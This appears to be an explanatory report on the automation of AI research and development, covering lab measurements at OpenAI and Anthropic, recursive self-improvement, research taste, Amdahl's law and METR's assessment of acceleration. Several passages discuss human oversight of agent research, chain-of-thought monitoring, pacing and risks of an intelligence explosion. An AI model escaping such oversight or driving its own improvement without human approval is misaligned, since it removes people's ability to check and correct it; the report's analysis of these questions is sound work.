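# Automating AI research and development: measuring it, pacing it and keeping it safe

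## How AI research is done and what it means to automate it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to develop AI systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), defines AI R&D as the scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, designing better hardware and making tools for models to use. The report counts any use of AI that speeds up this work as automation, and reserves the term "full automation" for cases where AI systems drive the entire process.

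Most of this work happens at a few companies, called frontier labs, that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their staff already leave much of the programming to AI. As of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code the company merged, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

### The basic terms

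An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts, a little at a time, until the model performs well. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed", because developers mostly repeat one simple optimization step using an enormous amount of computing power, or *compute*. Labs need compute to train models, run experiments and run the finished models. Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to larger computers, and says that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute.

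Training has roughly two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. During *reinforcement learning*, it attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. Reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. It also taught models to reason in writing before they answer. This written reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, matters for safety because people and monitoring software can read it.

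An *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. It can spend hours writing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again, and it can delegate parts of the task to other agents.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the amount of capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Anthropic's November 2026 video for investors, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed, gives an example. Suppose a model of a certain intelligence takes 100 units of compute to train. After a discovery that makes training four times as efficient, the lab can train the same model with 25 units, or it can use all 100 to train a better model that would previously have needed 400. Such gains multiply, so a second discovery that made training 1.5 times as efficient would bring the total gain to a factor of six.

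### One improvement, from idea to training run

Much AI research consists of finding gains of this kind and getting them into the next model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work into more than sixty tasks and groups them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs. Its entry for computer research scientists is too general to show which parts of the job AI has taken over.)

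An invented example shows what each phase involves. A researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics with less compute if its training problems came in order of difficulty.

The lab has to *decide* whether the idea deserves a share of the cluster, and which other project will get less. The researcher then *designs* an experiment, choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with, and what result would count as a success. Someone has to *build* it by writing the code that ranks the problems, assembling the dataset and preparing the test. The lab can then *run* two small training runs, one with sorted problems and one with shuffled ones. This is laborious, since staff or agents have to watch for runs that go wrong, restore them, and keep thousands of chips working.

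Suppose the sorted run reaches the same score with a fifth less compute. The researcher must then *analyze* the result to find out whether it was due to luck, whether test problems had leaked into the training data, and whether the gain will hold in a larger model. Finally, the researcher has to *communicate* the finding, colleagues raise objections, and someone decides whether to continue.

If the researchers continue, they take the idea through the same phases again at a larger scale. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), it is an open question how far small experiments can substitute for large ones. If the gain holds, engineers add the change to the next model's core training run, which can take three months or more. A mistake at any point can spoil the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that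 capabilities advance only when all the steps go right together.

The phases call for different skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). Building and running are mostly engineering. Deciding and designing depend more on *research taste*, the skill of choosing problems, judging which results to trust and dropping dead ends. Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research taste. It considers the objection that this remaining human part is the part that counts. It replies that breakthroughs are years apart and that progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says agents do well. People who give more weight to rare ideas will expect less from automation.

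Epoch AI also rates how far AI has taken over each task, on a scale that Anthropic has since adopted for its own reporting.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
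| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the calls and put the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve |
| 5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that a person can approve work at level 4 without understanding it. The list of tasks is also limited, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because it describes how people do research. AI systems might not need some of the tasks, such as writing memos, or might make progress in ways the list leaves out.

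### The feedback loop

AI research differs from most other work that AI could automate because its product can be used directly to do more AI research. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, since they can do more of the tasks, faster and in many copies at once. That workforce then produces still better AI systems. In the example above, the lab puts the compute it saves into a stronger model, which helps to find the next saving. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*, or RSI.

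This kind of feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computer chips. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may be different because it would do much more of the work, so that each advance speeds up a growing share of the process. Labs can also use software improvements almost immediately, while better hardware has to wait for factories and construction.

I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, described this idea in 1964. He wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Chan and colleagues now use the term for an acceleration in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed the idea further in the 2000s and 2010s. It remained theoretical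 until language models learned to program.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop in Good's argument can run through a whole organization of people, agents, automated tests and data centers, not just a program that rewrites its own code. It adds that a lab's increased use of AI is not enough to show that a loop exists, because the gains from one round must also increase the capacity to make gains in the next.

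People use "RSI" in a broad and a strict sense, so some public statements look contradictory. Anthropic's June essay uses the strict sense, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and concludes that "we are not there yet". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that RSI "is starting to happen across the industry". He was using the broad sense, AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which is compatible with people still directing the work. *Full RSI* is the clearer name for the strict sense, in which the loop needs no human researchers. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, reports that as of October 2026 no system that a lab had disclosed set its own research agenda or designed its successors.

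OpenAI has put dates on its ambitions. In the fall of 2025 it set itself two goals:

- An **automated research intern** by September 2026. By OpenAI's definition, such a system works under human direction on research tasks that people have clearly specified, some of them big enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days. On September 6, 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.
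- An **automated AI researcher** by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI says that it should work under human supervision to advance both deep learning (the technique behind current models) and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend.

Going from the automated intern to the automated researcher mostly requires research taste, because the researcher would have to find its own questions instead of getting them from people.

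Pachocki says OpenAI is aiming at RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company also hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment and build defenses against dangerous AI. Yet Pachocki does not think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term, and calls for labs to slow down where safety requires it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that labs instead train AI specifically to do research with people, which they consider safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself.

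### Most of the tasks, all of the tasks, and faster progress

People often conflate three claims: that AI does most of the tasks in AI research, that it does all of them, and that AI progress has become much faster. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Anthropic calls AI development "substantially automated" when AI does most of the tasks. People may have few tasks left at that point, but they still set the direction for the rest of the work and judge the results.

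Having AI do all of the tasks is a much stronger condition. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organization Apollo Research, divide the work into execution, review and decision-making. Decision-making includes choosing research questions and approving a costly training run or the release of a model. They call the handover complete only when agents have the ability and the authority to do all of this with no person involved. By that standard, a lab whose agents could do everything but whose executives still approve each training run has not fully automated its research. OpenAI's automated AI researcher would not meet the standard either, because it would work under supervision.

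Progress may not speed up in step with automation. Chan and colleagues name four things that could hold it back even if AI did all the work: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation for a long time, and some processes, such as training runs, take time. Progress could also speed up well before AI does everything, as Epoch AI notes. Experts disagree about how much acceleration to expect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence mixed. At the Georgetown workshop, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or an early plateau.

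The link between automation and speed is partly arithmetic. Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the overall speedup when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 days on work that agents could do and 4 days on decisions and review, and a training run takes the other 6. If agents do the 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 4 + 6 = 19 days. It is then about 5.3 times as fast, although AI has sped up nine-tenths of it tenfold. With infinitely fast agents, it would still take 10 days.

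The same calculation shows why labs feel pressure to automate the last human steps. The 4 days of human work were 4 percent of the original project, but they are 21 percent of the 19-day project and would be 40 percent if the agents were infinitely fast. Pistillo and colleagues argue that, as automation advances, a lab therefore gives up more by not automating these steps, especially when it has competitors. This problem has already appeared at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

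Even full automation would be limited by the training run, which takes 6 days whether people or agents are in charge. If agents also took over the 4 days of decisions and review, at the same tenfold speed, the project would take 15.4 days and be 6.5 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, but a lab with cheap labor may change the job. It can test twenty ideas where it used to test two, or look for ways to shorten the training run. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) discusses Amdahl's law alongside Gustafson's law of 1988, which covers the case where extra capacity goes into a larger problem instead of an earlier finish. Amdahl's law is therefore a good guide to where delays will build up, but it is poor at forecasting how fast a lab will go.

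### The decisions ahead

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, report. Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of a scale-up so that safety work can keep up. It is one of several decisions that labs and governments face:

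- They have to judge how far automation has gone and whether it is speeding up progress, largely from data that only the labs hold.
- They have to choose which estimate of the possible acceleration to plan for.
- They have to set the thresholds at which stronger safeguards apply, and settle which outsiders may check them.
- A lab with capable agents has to choose between scaling up their work gradually and doing it rapidly.
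- It has to divide its compute between making models more capable, safety research and monitoring.
- It has to arrange oversight of research that agents produce faster than people can read it.
- It has to decide how much of its safety research to hand to AI, including research on whether AI is safe.
- Labs and governments have to agree on what would justify slowing down or pausing, and on how to confirm that everyone has done so.

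## What AI does in the labs now and what full automation still lacks

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic published this estimate on September 17, 2026, as part of its new R&D Automation Index. "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person still supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4, which leaves roughly two-thirds at level 3, where Claude works alongside people under their close direction. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

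Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that labs have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The figure can rise because models improve or because staff learn to hand over whole tasks instead of pieces.

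### Use and success at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own measurements in September and November 2026. The simplest one counts how long agents run. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays make 24.8 agent-hours. Many agents run at once, and the figure does not measure how much they get done.

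By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Calendar days include weekends, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 3.1. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth.

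Researchers at OpenAI value coding agents highly. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

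Success rates are more informative than running time. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier look at the tasks that researchers had given to agents and judge whether the agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
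|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents therefore still failed at, or needed help with, about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks of this length from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

These rates describe the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed as the models improved. This could bias the success rate downward if researchers came to trust agents with harder tasks, or upward if they learned which tasks suit agents.

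### The six phases

AI agents' success on research tasks at OpenAI varies more with the kind of task than with its length. The table's figures come from OpenAI's November report, some through OpenAI's own summary and others through TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

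| Work given to agents | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole phase) | 69% |
| Analysis (whole phase) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

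People still do nearly all of the deciding. Between January and August, OpenAI's researchers increased their use of agents in every phase of their work, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Users outside the labs divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. To replace people in this role, agents would have to choose between projects that compete for the same compute, sometimes months before anyone can tell which choice was right, and executives would have to let them commit the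 money.

In *design*, the human share has begun to shrink. OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited every idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers in post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. These accounts rely on memory, and researchers may be inclined to credit themselves, but the pretraining team's answers did change between the two models.

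Agents can already design experiments once someone has chosen the question and decided how to score answers. In an Anthropic project on supervising AI, agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. For full automation, agents would still have to learn to turn a vague question into an experiment that can settle it.

Agents do the most work in the *building* phase. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the work would not have happened without agents. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated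 that a person would have needed four years to do the same.

These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's success rates of 25 to 43 percent for building tasks, because the two companies measure different things. Anthropic counts lines of code that reached its codebase, including those that a person had to correct and request again, while OpenAI counts tasks that an agent finished without help. An agent can write nearly all the code for a project and still need a person's help to finish it. TechRadar adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. For labs that want to remove people from this phase, getting agents to notice their own mistakes therefore now matters more than getting them to write more code.

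Agents do best at building when they can measure their own progress. For each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the result does not mean real training runs would become 52 times as fast. The comparisons between models and with the researcher are more meaningful.

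Agents' success at *running* experiments varies by task. At OpenAI, they succeed at 79 percent of tasks that involve watching a training run, their best result, but only 35 percent of those that involve launching one, which is among their weaker results. Agents are also good at diagnosing failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams saw attendance fall at their office hours for troubleshooting, and one has stopped holding them. But large training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips for months, still need a person on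 call because agents fail at about one monitoring task in five.

Agents succeed at *analysis* somewhat more than half the time, and people still decide which results to believe. Reading a chart or comparing two runs is easy to delegate, but a subtle misinterpretation can send a project in the wrong direction for weeks before anyone notices. To take over this work, agents would need to question results that look good, and to tell whether a failed experiment is evidence against the idea or was only too small.

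*Communication* is probably the smallest obstacle, since agents could pass findings to each other directly. They would still have to report to their supervisors, and supervision is harder when a report's main point is buried in detail.

### Tests on experts' own questions

The labs' data are weakest on design and analysis, where success is hard to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these phases with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' own authors graded what the agents wrote. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when new data no longer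 resemble the data a model was built to handle.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, a separate budget for experiments and full web access. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other a 1.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. This was better than expected, since nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

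The agents failed through poor judgment. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors and impressed them, but the agents soon dropped these ideas after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the paper's author Viet Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

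The agents consulted AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have reconsidered the approach. This suggests that current models are better at recognizing weak research than at improving it. If so, a lab could train models to have better judgment by using AI reviews as the score in reinforcement learning. However, the study cannot confirm that the reviewers can tell weak research from strong, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive.

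Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running in the agent software built for it, and saw nearly all the same failures. The lead researchers say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay on the study, that they are known for their position in the debate on RSI and that this could have influenced their choices. They recruited collaborators with other views and published most of the material.

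Both labs have since released stronger models, but these do not necessarily have better judgment. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but struggling to work out what the user wanted. A test repeated as models improve would be better evidence than one commentator's impression. Epoch AI has proposed one, in which evaluators choose tasks that people routinely do at work and see how well agents do them.

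### The dispute over research taste

Almost everyone agrees that agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing it. They disagree about how much this matters.

Anthropic argues that research taste matters less than people think, because most progress is incremental. Even if Claude never acquires good taste, a researcher who spends nearly all of the day setting directions while agents do the rest can direct far more work than before. Anthropic also thinks that taste may turn out to be an ordinary capability that models lack for a time and then acquire, and cites explaining jokes as an earlier case.

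Some older evidence supports the first part of this argument. In interviews with Epoch AI, AI researchers said they come up with hypotheses quickly and spend most of their time on implementation. Automating implementation would then free most of their hours. But they also called both hypotheses and implementation crucial, and the time a task takes is a poor guide to its importance.

The shadow evaluation paper disagrees. It expects agents to bring fast progress wherever success is easy to check, such as in making existing models cheaper to run. It does not expect this to lead to RSI across all AI research, because researchers also have to decide which hypotheses are worth testing, what evidence would settle a question, and when to start again. If agents cannot make these decisions, Amdahl's law will keep the overall gain small.

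As AI makes research ideas easier to carry out, good judgment about which ones to pursue can become more valuable. Anthropic says that its employees now produce far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Suppose that agents supply 200 plausible ideas in a quarter and the lab has enough compute to test 20 of them at a large scale. If an experienced researcher chooses the 20 and one in four succeeds, the lab gets five improvements. If an agent chooses them and one in ten succeeds, it gets two. Faster coding does not close this gap, but better small experiments might, since they would make the choice easier and agents are good at running them.

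Anthropic has tried to measure research taste directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

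Anthropic acknowledges that the test favors the models, because it includes only moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In a footnote, the company reports that on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

A rough calculation combines the two results. If researchers go astray in a fraction *q* of their decisions, the model's step is better in 0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) of all cases. The model would be the better guide overall only if *q* were above about 0.68, and experienced staff are unlikely to go wrong that often. A model that is right in 64 percent of the cases where researchers go astray could still be very useful as a second opinion, if the researcher can tell when to follow its suggestion, which itself takes taste. The improvement from 51 to 64 percent in five months is better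 evidence for Anthropic's view than the 64 percent figure itself.

The 52-fold speedup shows what agents can do once someone else has chosen the goal and the metric, so it supports the claim about incremental work but is not evidence about taste. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by a Claude model. In these tasks, the engineer could not say in advance what the answer would look like. But many of them still have a built-in check, such as whether a job has stopped crashing, and research questions often lack one.

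The shadow evaluation is the most direct evidence that agents lack taste, but it tested whether they could write an original paper for a top conference, and a frontier lab may need much less of that kind of research. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much on improving well-defined scores. Outsiders have little evidence on this because labs keep the details of their best ideas secret.

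In the fall of 2026, Anthropic let the outside evaluator METR inspect internal data and interview staff. One of METR's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's interviews about the origin of ideas point the same way. Together they suggest that taste still limits what the labs can automate, and that Anthropic's argument about incremental work describes most of the hours worked better than it describes the decisive contributions.

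It is harder to say how long the human advantage in research taste will last. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that they were still better than the models at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with newer models and more papers. If agents begin to pass it, the case for a lasting human advantage will be much weaker.

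## Judging whether AI is speeding up AI progress

The fullest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the nonprofit published on November 5 after an eleven-week investigation. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because much of a gain in individual productivity does not translate into faster model improvement. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI, such as more compute or staff, so a faster trend alone does not show that AI caused it.

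### From productivity to progress

Suppose agents make 80 percent of a lab's research work 12 times as fast and don't speed up the other 20 percent. By Amdahl's law, output per researcher rises to 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 3.75 times its earlier level. The work that agents don't speed up then takes three-quarters of the researchers' time.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a lab with 3.75 times the research labor does not necessarily have 3.75 times the chips. Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the rate of progress is proportional to *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is research labor and *C* is compute for experiments. If labor and compute matter equally, *a* is one half, so if compute stays fixed, the rate of progress grows with the square root of labor. The square root of 3.75 is about 1.9, so the lab would improve its algorithms about 1.9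 times as fast.

Capabilities grow partly because of better algorithms and partly because labs train models with more compute. Faster research does not directly speed up the growth in training compute. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, overall progress would now be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9, or about 1.5 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much of the work agents speed up:

| Share of work that becomes 12 times as fast | Output per researcher | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress, if compute supplied half |
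|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 80% | 3.75 times | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |
| 95% | 7.7 times | 2.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace of AI progress in METR's assessment to the productivity gain it implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. For overall progress to double without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain, and squares it to get a labor speedup of 4 to 9 times. Faster researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's final estimate is that AI now speeds up researchers about tenfold,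 as if they had ten days for each day that passes outside the lab.

Cotra points out that this is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported. But the agreement is weak support, because nobody has measured the exponent *a* well. If *a* were one third, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take 27 times the labor rather than 9.

### Surveys, trials and lines of code

The quickest way to measure a productivity gain is to ask the people who have it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the twelvefold figure is the average answer from employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that gain. In a July 2026 note on measuring agents, METR cited self-reported gains of about fourfold for the still earlier Mythos Preview, and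 of about twofold from its own research.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the twelvefold figure very weak evidence. The figure came from informal Slack polls that employees answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

Even a careful respondent would find the question hard, because they have to imagine doing their present job without tools they use all day and decide what "productive" means. So in a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about the speed and the value of people's work. Suppose an agent takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a researcher twelve. The researcher can now build dashboards 12 times as fast, but if the dashboard was never worth twelve hours, the value of the researcher's work has risen by much less.

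In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected to a staff survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk. After Anthropic published the fourfold figure, the safety organization Redwood Research asked, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

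A controlled trial doesn't depend on such judgments. The experimenters decide at random whether a developer may use AI on each task, then compare how long the tasks take. METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools are long out of date, so the slowdown is only of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgment is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

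METR started a larger trial in August 2025 but decided its data were unreliable, as it explains in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence makes the measured speedup too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers. Some of those who stayed chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI, and some said the quality of their work differed with and without it. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, and a trial at a frontier lab would also slow down expensive research.

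Work records are an alternative. In METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff using the agent Claude Code. Such transcripts can put an upper bound on the time saved, but the true gain may be much smaller because people give agents the tasks that agents are suited to, including some that people would otherwise have skipped.

Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Kwa argues that if each line is as good as before, all the standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. For example, in a Cobb-Douglas function for a single researcher's work, if coding has a weight of one third and the rest of the job stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. The argument's weak point is its assumption that quality hasn't fallen,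 and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

### Benchmark trends

Benchmarks measure the models themselves. Since any one test stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a method from exam design that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, so evaluators can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic computes its own version, called AECI. To measure acceleration, analysts divide the points gained per year after some date by the points gained per year before it.

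The result of a test for acceleration depends on which models it includes. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar problem with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. To guard against such effects, Epoch AI tests for acceleration with four versions of its data. For example, one version includes only models that set a record on release, and another includes only the main numbered releases of three large labs.

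Benchmarks also favor tasks that a computer can grade. In March 2026 METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code that passed a popular benchmark's tests. A constant gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work would not distort an estimate of acceleration, because the estimate only compares scores with earlier scores on the same scale. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, which would distort the estimate. Naam compares forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less of it.

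An index can also miss improvements. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described an unreleased model, Model 2, that scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, a gap equal to about a month of progress. But Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 had a much larger advantage on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not polish its general skills. Such improvements matter most for speeding up research, and a general index may barely reflect them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

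### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

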